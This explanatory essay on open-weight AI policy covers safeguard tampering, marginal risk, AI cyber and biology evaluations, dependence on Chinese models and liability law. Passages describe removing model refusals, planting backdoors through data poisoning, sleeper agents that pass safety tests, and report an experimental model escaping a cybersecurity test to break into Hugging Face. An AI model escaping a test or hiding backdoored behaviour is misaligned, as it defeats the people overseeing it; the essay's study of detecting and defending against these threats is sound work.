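Because the safeguards may not last, a developer needs to know what its model can do without them. Ordinary safety tests question the model as released, so they mainly measure its refusals. A tampering test measures the model after the developer has tried its best to remove the safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats such tests as necessary for judging the worst case. They become more important as models grow. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* found that the difference between a model with and without its safeguards often widens with size.

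Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing its model after deliberate tampering. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways of tracing copies. Developers may use safeguards they do not report, but outsiders cannot check them.

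Staged release gives a developer time to find problems while it can still fix them. The developer might first let selected testers use the model on its own servers, then open access to the public, and publish the weights last. Until then, the developer has all the controls of a closed model and can watch how people try to misuse it. A developer could also publish most of the model and keep some layers on a server, but attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and constant communication with the server slows the model.

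The Chinese company Z.AI took the first approach with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing the risk of misuse, it first had security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This was a change for Z.AI. The report on its earlier GLM-4.5 was among those that mentioned none of the safeguards Casper and colleagues looked for.

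Three months later Z.AI and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published guidance for other developers, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It argues that an ability that would be acceptable in a closed model can be too dangerous in an open one, since the developer of a closed model can still monitor its users. The framework sorts models into three zones. A model is green, and can be published in full, if its risk is acceptable even after somebody strips its safeguards or trains it for harm. A yellow model calls for restricted or gradual release, and a red one should not be released until the developer has reassessed it. The boundaries depend on an overall judgement about the model, its likely users and society's defences, so two companies could put the same model in different zones. Z.AI also has a commercial interest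 in where those boundaries lie. Even so, the framework gives developers a definite reason to hold back a model that would pass ordinary safety tests.

A developer can try to trace a model after release by watermarking its weights with a hidden pattern that identifies copies. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights statistically to see whether one descends from the other. These methods could help an investigator find the origin of a harmful model, or help a website remove altered versions. But existing watermarks can become undetectable after common changes such as fine-tuning or compression, and comparing all the models on Hugging Face would take millions of pairwise tests. Tracing also does nothing about copies on private computers, though if a website stops offering a model, new users will find it harder to get, which can slow its spread.

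### What "safe enough" can mean

No safeguard in the weights can withstand unlimited effort, because an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch. Proud and Fram therefore describe the goal as making harmful skills as hard as possible to recover without destroying useful ones. On this view, a safeguard is good enough if the people who want to remove it lack the resources to do so, or have an easier way to do the same harm.

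It is hard to say how difficult the present defences make an attack. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training in absolute terms. Their own attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more. They think good training material may be the main obstacle, since the harmless biology collection they used, together with its test questions, had cost other researchers over $200,000 to make. Dangerous material would presumably require rarer expertise. But nobody knows how good the material has to be, and once someone has assembled it, others can copy it.

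Anyone who removes a model's safeguards can publish the altered version. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and attackers with resources comparable to the original developer's. An ordinary user does not have to remove any safeguards if a professional team has already done so and published the result. A defence that would stop 99% of individual users may therefore protect very little if the remaining 1% share their work. The average difficulty of tampering is a poor guide to safety, which depends on whether anyone with the necessary skill is willing to tamper with the model and share the result. The thousands of altered models on Hugging Face suggest that many people are willing to do this to remove ordinary refusals.

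A developer can avoid this problem if the model would not be dangerous even without its safeguards. OpenAI used this standard for gpt-oss, and Tse and colleagues use it for their green zone. The developer has to predict what a skilled attacker could get out of the model, including with better techniques developed after release, but doesn't have to prove that its safeguards will last. As models become more capable, fewer of the strongest ones will meet this standard. A developer whose model fails it could filter the training data more strictly, give defenders access first, or keep the weights private. The UK AI Security Institute includes keeping weights private in its list of safeguards.

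## How much extra harm does releasing the weights make possible?

Even a model with no safeguards left adds danger only if it helps people do harm they could not already do, or could not do as cheaply. Someone who wants to send fraudulent emails could write them by hand, ask a hosted chatbot or download a model. Researchers therefore judge a release by trying to estimate its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools and models allow.

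### Six steps to an estimate

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for making this estimate. The steps are easiest to follow with one of their own examples, AI that searches software for security flaws:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they range from lone hackers to governments.
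2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Hackers have long had free tools that look for flaws. An attacker needs to find only one, while a defender has to worry about all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies can run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders to report flaws, and build systems in layers so that one flaw does not expose everything.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model to find flaws automatically. A closed model might not have stopped them either, because its developer cannot easily tell an attacker's search from a defender's.
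5. Ask how easily people could defend against whatever is new. Defenders can use AI too, and they have better access to their own systems.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. In this example, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically favour attackers.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low for this use of AI but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. Those six could still be right about the danger, but they did not show that open models had increased it.

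The US government used the same idea in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised President Biden on open weights. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) found too little evidence to say either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* therefore advised against restricting weights "at this time", while keeping the option open. The agency wanted the government to track how long open models took to match the abilities of the leading closed ones. It also admitted that the evidence it was waiting for might appear only after somebody had developed or released a dangerous model.

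That advice is now out of date. Governments have since measured the lag that NTIA wanted them to track, and open models can now carry out attacks that they couldn't in 2024. Chinese companies also lead in open models, so an American ban on publishing weights would not stop many of the most important releases.

### How far open models trail closed ones at hacking

Hacking is easier to measure than most dangerous abilities because researchers can let a model attack a simulated network and record how far it gets. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models.

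The institute began with 70 narrow tasks, such as breaking into a website or working out how a program operates without its source code. They ranged from 18 that suited a technical person with little security experience to 8 that normally required an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

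The institute also ran a longer test called The Last Ones, in which a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 at first but stalled at step 11.

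From these results, AISI estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking in its time.

The open models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. A full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures overstate DeepSeek's cost advantage because its runs achieved less. A fairer comparison pairs each open model with an Opus model and uses only the tasks that both solved every time. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

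The institute made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It gives less weight to the simulated networks than to the 70 tasks because it had fewer networks. A model that stalls in a network may lack hacking skill or may just be bad at sticking to a long plan. The networks also had no defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences for the model. The results cover only hacking, so they cannot show how far open models trail in other fields, such as biology.

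Later in July, shortly before Moonshot published the weights, the British institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it well behind the best American models. On the simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for those models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2% on a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, while the best American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, being able to run any code on the target machine, whereas the best American models did so for about half of the 41 flaws.

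However, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way into the network. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers cannot do that.

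The next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, caught up with Claude Mythos 5. Moonshot released the model in October 2026 and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one of these networks, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. With so few attempts, these differences could easily be due to chance. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42.

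Neither model completed the hardest network, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already broken into. The tests again had no human defenders, and the institute cautions that the results do not necessarily show that a model could get into a well-defended network.

The gap between open and closed models has stayed about the same since July, but both kinds have become much better at hacking. In June 2026 the US government could stop foreigners from using Mythos 5 by sending Anthropic a letter. Five months later, anyone with suitable hardware could download a model that did about as well on these tests. The delay still gives companies time to find and patch flaws before attackers can use the same abilities without supervision. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed ones in 2027.

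These results also give reason to question the assumptions behind the low estimate from 2024. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards the view that AI may help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. One reason is that AI tools are too unreliable for defenders to trust fully in the systems that most need protection, while attackers can tolerate many failures.

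### Would an attacker need 2,000 GPUs?

In the 2023 interview, LeCun doubted that criminals or terrorists could exploit open models. "They would need access to 2,000 GPUs somewhere that nobody can detect," he said in remarks quoted by Business Insider. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most of the calculations in AI. He said that not even China had such access, because of the American embargo on chips, and that criminals or terrorists would also need enough money and talent.

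His figure is reasonable for training a model. Meta used 3.3 million GPU-hours to train the Llama 2 models, which would take 2,000 GPUs about ten weeks. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost at around $6 million at early 2024 prices. But someone who downloads Llama 2 gets the trained model for free and only has to run or adapt it.

| What the attacker does | Example | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|
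| Trains models from scratch | Llama 2 | 3.3 million GPU-hours, about $6 million |
| Trains a finished model to be as dangerous as possible | The attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss | A budget of over $1 million |
| Removes a model's refusals | The Financial Times' test on Llama 3.3 | Under ten minutes, without specialist hardware |
| Runs a long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro | $46 or $1.19 per run |

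The largest open models need powerful hardware. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 500 gigabytes, far more than a gaming graphics card can hold. It would fit on eight of the 80-gigabyte GPUs that Meta used for Llama 2, which would cost less than $15 an hour to rent at the 2024 price of $1.80 per GPU-hour. An attacker who wanted to run many copies at once would need more, but one copy needs far fewer than 2,000 GPUs. Many image generators are much smaller and can run on a phone or laptop.

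Eight GPUs are also easier to hide than 2,000. A company that hosts open models for its customers knows which models they use, and could work with the models' developers to look for misuse. Attackers can avoid such companies by renting general-purpose servers or buying their own.

LeCun's points about money and talent are stronger. Someone who wants to teach a model new dangerous skills needs expertise, good training material and a large budget. The AI attackers in the simulated networks also started with access to the network, which a real criminal would have to obtain. LeCun may have been talking about something more ambitious than ordinary crime, since Business Insider presented his remark as a response to the fear that terrorists could use open-source AI to take over the world. But for ordinary crime, the 2,000-GPU figure is wrong, because it describes the hardware needed to create a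 model rather than to use one.

### Help with biology

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested the larger of the two models by doing to it what an attacker might do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that this attacker had technical expertise and over $1 million to spend on computing, but not the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

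They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and receives a reward for doing well. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and answer expert questions, including questions about laboratory procedures to which another model had added mistakes. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

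The researchers compared the results with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. They used o3 as a reference because OpenAI had already rated it below the company's "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It generally beat the open models. In further tests by the non-profit SecureBio, gpt-oss roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web access. The hacking training barely helped. The altered model never beat o3 on the hacking tests, and neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

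Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but would not advance them significantly. This helped persuade OpenAI to publish the weights. OpenAI was judging its own product, but the conclusion is more credible because the researchers did not give the other open models the same malicious training, which should have made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. However, the researchers had fairly little training data and used simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. Most of the test questions were also harmless substitutes for dangerous ones.

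A model that answers questions well may still be of little help with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off.

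The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to learn techniques for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

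Only nine people succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, and other results hint at one. In the group with language models, 68.8% managed to grow cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with language models also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62 times. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

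The trial is good evidence that the best models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into capable virologists. Since the participants used closed models with their filters off, it also suggests that an open model of similar ability would not have done so. It did not measure how much the same models would have helped a trained biologist, or how much today's models would help a novice. According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping a moderately resourced state programme to develop weapons of mass destruction.

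### Abuse imagery

The evidence on biological weapons comes from experiments, but people already use altered open image generators to make child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove such material online, recorded 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. That was 14% more than the year before, according to the charity's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

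The number of videos grew far more than the total. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* counts 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Together with the total, this implies that still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600. IWF's analysts think that some offenders switched to video, and say that several open video generators released in 2025 became popular with offenders immediately. The charity is cautious about the cause, and its figures depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports, so they do not measure how much material exists.

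The six steps explain why Kapoor and colleagues reached such different conclusions about sexual images and hacking. People could already make fake sexual images with Photoshop, and a service on the messaging app Telegram had used an older kind of AI to make over 100,000 of them. But open models let someone train an image generator on pictures of a particular person, then share it with people who have no technical skill. Developers can block requests for fake sexual images if their generator is closed, but users can easily remove the block from an open one.

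Defence is also harder, because victims have no equivalent of the patch a company can apply to a software flaw. The generators are small enough to run on ordinary devices, so Kapoor and colleagues thought it was generally impractical to stop them from spreading. They saw more hope in acting against versions made specifically for abuse, and against the websites and social media platforms where people share the images.

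### When small steps add up

Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to the risk from existing ones, yet the total risk can grow substantially over many releases. If each new open model makes a certain attack 10% more likely to succeed than the last one did, the attack is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed after ten releases. Wallace and colleagues warn about this in their study of gpt-oss, and advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

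The amount of extra harm also depends on what the release is compared with. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 added no new hacking ability to the world if the comparison includes closed models, since several of those were better. But the model got six steps further through the simulated attack than GLM-5.2, and it finished an attack that only closed models had finished in the institutes' earlier tests. Compared with a world that had no open models, the release added a great deal. Zhang notes that estimates of marginal risk can mislead because people need to agree on a baseline, which is often hard to establish.

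NTIA's definition of marginal risk includes closed models in the baseline. This makes sense if attackers can already use those models, as some do. Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have used AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks, according to a New York Times report cited in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). But a closed model's developer can ban such users once it notices them. If an open model has the same abilities, comparing only abilities makes its release look harmless, even though nobody can ban its users.

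A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would stop the baseline from moving with every release. But developers would sometimes have to withhold a model when anyone could already download an equally dangerous one, which would do little for safety. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore has good reason to consider marginal risk, while a government needs to track the total risk. Wallace and colleagues expect the problem to grow, since even small open models may reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

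## Who gains control when weights are open?

Open weights take control from the developer and give some of it to whoever runs the model. Hugging Face benefited from this in July 2026, after an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into its systems. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions. To continue the investigation, Hugging Face's staff ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers. Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, concludes that organisations need a capable model that doesn't depend on another company's safety policies before an attack happens.

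### What users gain

A company that runs its own copy of a model does not have to send its customers' data to the developer. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none of them. Even the congressional committees that criticised this arrangement accepted that customers' data are much less likely to go directly to China when the models run on American servers.

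Users also decide when to change versions. OpenAI's faulty update to GPT-4o reached everyone within days, but a business with its own copy of a model can test an update first or ignore it. This is particularly useful to makers of regulated products, who have to show that a device still works as it did when they tested it. But a business that ignores updates also misses the fixes they contain.

Nobody can cut off a user who has the weights and a computer to run them on. This became a practical advantage in June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic suspend Fable 5. Aspen Digital writes that organisations now have to plan for losing access to the best closed models.

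Few organisations own enough hardware to run the largest open models, so most will rent it. A hosting company may be able to see their data or refuse them service, as the developer of a closed model can. But these customers can move the same weights to another host, whereas only the developer and its partners can supply a closed model.

### What researchers can see

Someone who uses a model through an API sees little more than its answers. A researcher who has the weights can also record the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) uses activations to look for backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Backdoors are hard to find because the investigator usually knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour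 it sets off.

The researchers took a public model that they assumed was clean and trained it to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learned to imitate the suspect's everyday behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then gave both models a much more varied set of prompts and ranked the prompts' subjects by how far the two models' activations differed. A large difference suggests that the suspect is doing something unusual.

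In one test, researchers had trained the model being tested to quote Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. On one measure, the mismatch for such prompts was about 204 standard deviations above normal, compared with fewer than 4 for similar prompts not meant to trigger the quote. The method ranked the relevant subjects higher than chance in all eight backdoored models, and did the same for politically sensitive subjects in Qwen2.5, which was tested for censorship.

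The method works only if the investigator happens to try prompts fairly close to the trigger, and the researchers had chosen a few subjects close to it by hand. It also produces a list of suspicious subjects that somebody then has to investigate. Most of the models had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the best open models.

An investigator might also have a reliable sign of a backdoor and still not know how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French research institute Inria, examined models with a harmless backdoor that made them switch from English to French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's activations into simpler patterns. Some patterns showed almost perfectly whether a prompt contained the trigger, but they did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other patterns could suppress it.

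### How hard planted behaviour is to find

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by corrupting a tiny fraction of its training data. The attacker could be the original developer, someone who tampered with the developer's data, or anyone who later publishes a fine-tuned version. A business that downloads the compromised model may then build the backdoor into its own product.

Ordinary safety tests are poor protection against backdoors. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved helpfully in tests but turned harmful when, for example, a particular year appeared in their instructions. Such models pass standard safety evaluations, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains. The backdoors also survived safety training, and training the models against deliberately difficult prompts could teach them to hide the trigger better.

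In February 2026, Microsoft announced research towards a practical scanner to find backdoors in open-weight models in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*. The scanner relies on models memorising some of the examples an attacker used to plant the backdoor. It tries to make the model repeat those examples, looks for recurring phrases and tests whether any change the model's behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation when they tried it on a backdoor of their own. It is useful for screening, but a clean result doesn't prove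 that a large model is safe.

A business that runs its own copy can also monitor the model's activations while it works. In controlled tests, simple detectors predicted almost perfectly when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, even without examples of its trigger. But there may be no general way to detect backdoors. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites a proof by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find a well-made backdoor in some simple kinds of network, even with full access to the weights.

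Closed models can have backdoors too, and their customers have to trust the developer because they cannot run these scans. The advantage of a closed model is that once somebody finds a backdoor, the developer can repair the model for everyone.

### Depending on fewer companies, or on different ones?

LeCun's main argument for open models is that a few companies should not control everyone's AI assistants. A government or university that has a model's weights can adapt it to its own language and needs without asking permission. Hall reports that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, also questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies.

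However, a country that can run a model may be unable to build the next one. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the world's computing capacity and developed 59 significant AI models in 2025. China developed 35, and France and Britain developed one each. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026.

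A country that switches from American closed models to open ones may therefore come to depend on a few Chinese companies for improvements. This dependence is weaker, since the country can keep using the versions it has. But open weights spread power among users more than among developers.

### The dispute over Chinese models in American companies

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two committees of the US House of Representatives warned that American businesses were becoming dependent on Chinese open models. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to trace than the equipment, because anyone can download a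 model, adapt it, rename it and put it into another product.

Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on a model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model. Downloads also leave no payment records. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading model-sharing website over the previous year, but nobody knows how many of those copies ended up in American products.

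The evidence that the models are hard to replace is more mixed. The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on more than a trivial scale. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but said it could switch most other uses almost immediately. By comparison, removing telephone equipment took years. Dependence could still grow, since some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

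The chairmen also cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Ordinary tests miss this kind of conditional behaviour. The research doesn't show that anyone planted it, because training a model to censor those topics might have had the same effect by accident.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report's 12 recommendations. The chairmen want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and to keep them out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" that would show buyers which models a product contains. The bill of materials would directly address the problem with Composer 2 and be useful whatever country a model came from.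 A ban would be easiest to enforce against federal contractors, which the government can identify and inspect, but it would not stop criminals from using the same models.

When the committees questioned DoorDash in the summer, Chinese industry experts called the inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers, according to Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026). The Chinese Communist Party owns the newspaper, but the point about costs is plausible because the chairmen themselves found that American companies choose Chinese models partly because they are cheap.

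### An American alternative

The chairmen also want the United States to build its own open models, and so does Hedlin. He accepts that open models pose particular safety problems but argues that if the United States banned them, Chinese ones would spread anyway and American researchers would have less influence over their safety. He proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety, and favour such models when buying AI that agencies need to customise. He also wants the leading closed laboratories to sell other American developers the right to train on their models' answers.

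Hedlin's plan would give businesses more choice. Its safety benefits are less certain because they depend partly on safeguards that users cannot easily remove, and nobody has built such safeguards yet. Someone who wants a dangerous model could also download a different one instead of the safer American model.

Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December 2026, less than two weeks after the House report. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that customers had asked for one from an American provider. In a coding test based on Amazon's own work, Ergo solved 65.4% of tasks at $1.41 each, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 58.6% at $1.58, according to Amazon (2026). Kimi did better on most of the public tests Amazon reported, but the results suggest that American companies no longer have to give up much performance to avoid Chinese models.

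Amazon says that open weights put customers "in control of their AI". Its licence for Ergo lets them run, change and redistribute the model without a fee, subject to an acceptable-use policy. Companies that offer Ergo as a service need a separate agreement if their group's revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Amazon can probably enforce these terms against a well-known hosting company, but would probably struggle to enforce them against someone who runs Ergo privately. Amazon also designed Ergo to run fastest on its own chips, so customers who want the advertised speed will have to rent those chips from Amazon.

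### Who gains and who loses

An open release changes each party's control in a different way:

| Who | Control gained | Control lost |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Little, though it may gain influence and hosting customers | Power to monitor or ban users, and to repair or withdraw every copy |
| A business that runs the model | Choice of version, host and safeguards, and more privacy | The developer's automatic repairs and monitoring |
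| That business's customers | None directly | Often the ability to know which model they are using and who made it |
| Independent researchers | Access to the model's internals | Very little |
| The developer's government | Power to inspect the model without the company's consent | Power to stop all use by ordering one company to act |
| Other governments | A model that no foreign government can switch off | The chance to have a harmful model withdrawn by pressing its developer |
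| Criminals | A model that nobody can ban them from using | Nothing |

Open weights therefore make it harder for a developer or government to stop someone from using a model in private, but they don't weaken the control of a hospital that wants to keep the version it has tested. Governments also lose much less control over Airbnb than over an anonymous hacker, even if both download the same model, because they can find Airbnb, inspect its service and order it to use something else.

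## Why must drugs, cars and aircraft meet safety rules, and do the rules stop at the finished product?

LeCun gave drugs as an example of a technology that the law already covers. In the United States, a company can sell a new drug only after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. The law treats most everyday risks differently. People can cut down a tree in their own garden without asking the government, but if it lands on a neighbour's garage, they may have to pay for the damage. The threat of a lawsuit encourages them to be careful, and they can decide how much care the job needs.

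### When the threat of a lawsuit is too weak

The tree example comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), he identified four factors that affect which approach works better: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it, how likely the victims are to sue, and what each system costs to run.

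Shavell had put part of the argument into mathematical form in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Suppose a company spends x on precautions, and p(x), the probability of an accident, falls as x rises. If an accident would cause harm h, society does best when x + p(x) × h is as low as possible. But a company with assets of y cannot pay more than y, and victims sue only with probability q. The company therefore tries to minimise x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. For example, a company that could cause $100 million of harm, but has only $10 million in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, would take precautions as though the harm were only $5 million.

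Regulation has a different weakness, which is that an official who does not know how dangerous each company is has to set one standard for all of them. That standard will be too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. In a numerical example, Shavell imagined parties whose accidents would cost from $10,000 to $100,000. The best single standard required each party to spend $86.12 on precautions. Lawsuits alone worked better than this standard when the parties had $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of facing a suit, but the standard worked better when they had $60,000 and a 50% chance.

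He then combined the standard with the threat of a lawsuit. In the first case the best standard fell to $70, because the threat made most parties spend more than that anyway. In the second case the threat was too weak to add anything to the standard. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a country might want both systems, with regulation as a minimum.

For a drug maker, the first condition is mixed. The company usually knows more about its own drug than any official does, which favours lawsuits. But it knows only what it has investigated, and patients can hardly test a pill themselves. Shavell also points out that specialists at a regulator may be better at judging risks that require medical or epidemiological knowledge. An approval system partly solves this problem by making the company produce evidence and submit it to those specialists.

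A stronger reason to regulate is that some companies can't pay for the harm they cause. Shavell lists mass use of drugs with harmful side effects among the risks that can cause extremely large losses. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims fully. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence from environmental cases that this weakens the incentive to be careful. A very large drug company can often pay. In 2007, Merck agreed to set up a $4.85 billion fund for patients who had heart attacks or strokes while taking its painkiller Vioxx. A start-up with a single drug could not have paid that much. Governments could make such companies buy insurance, since insurers would charge more for riskier drugs, but someone would still have to work out which drugs were riskier.

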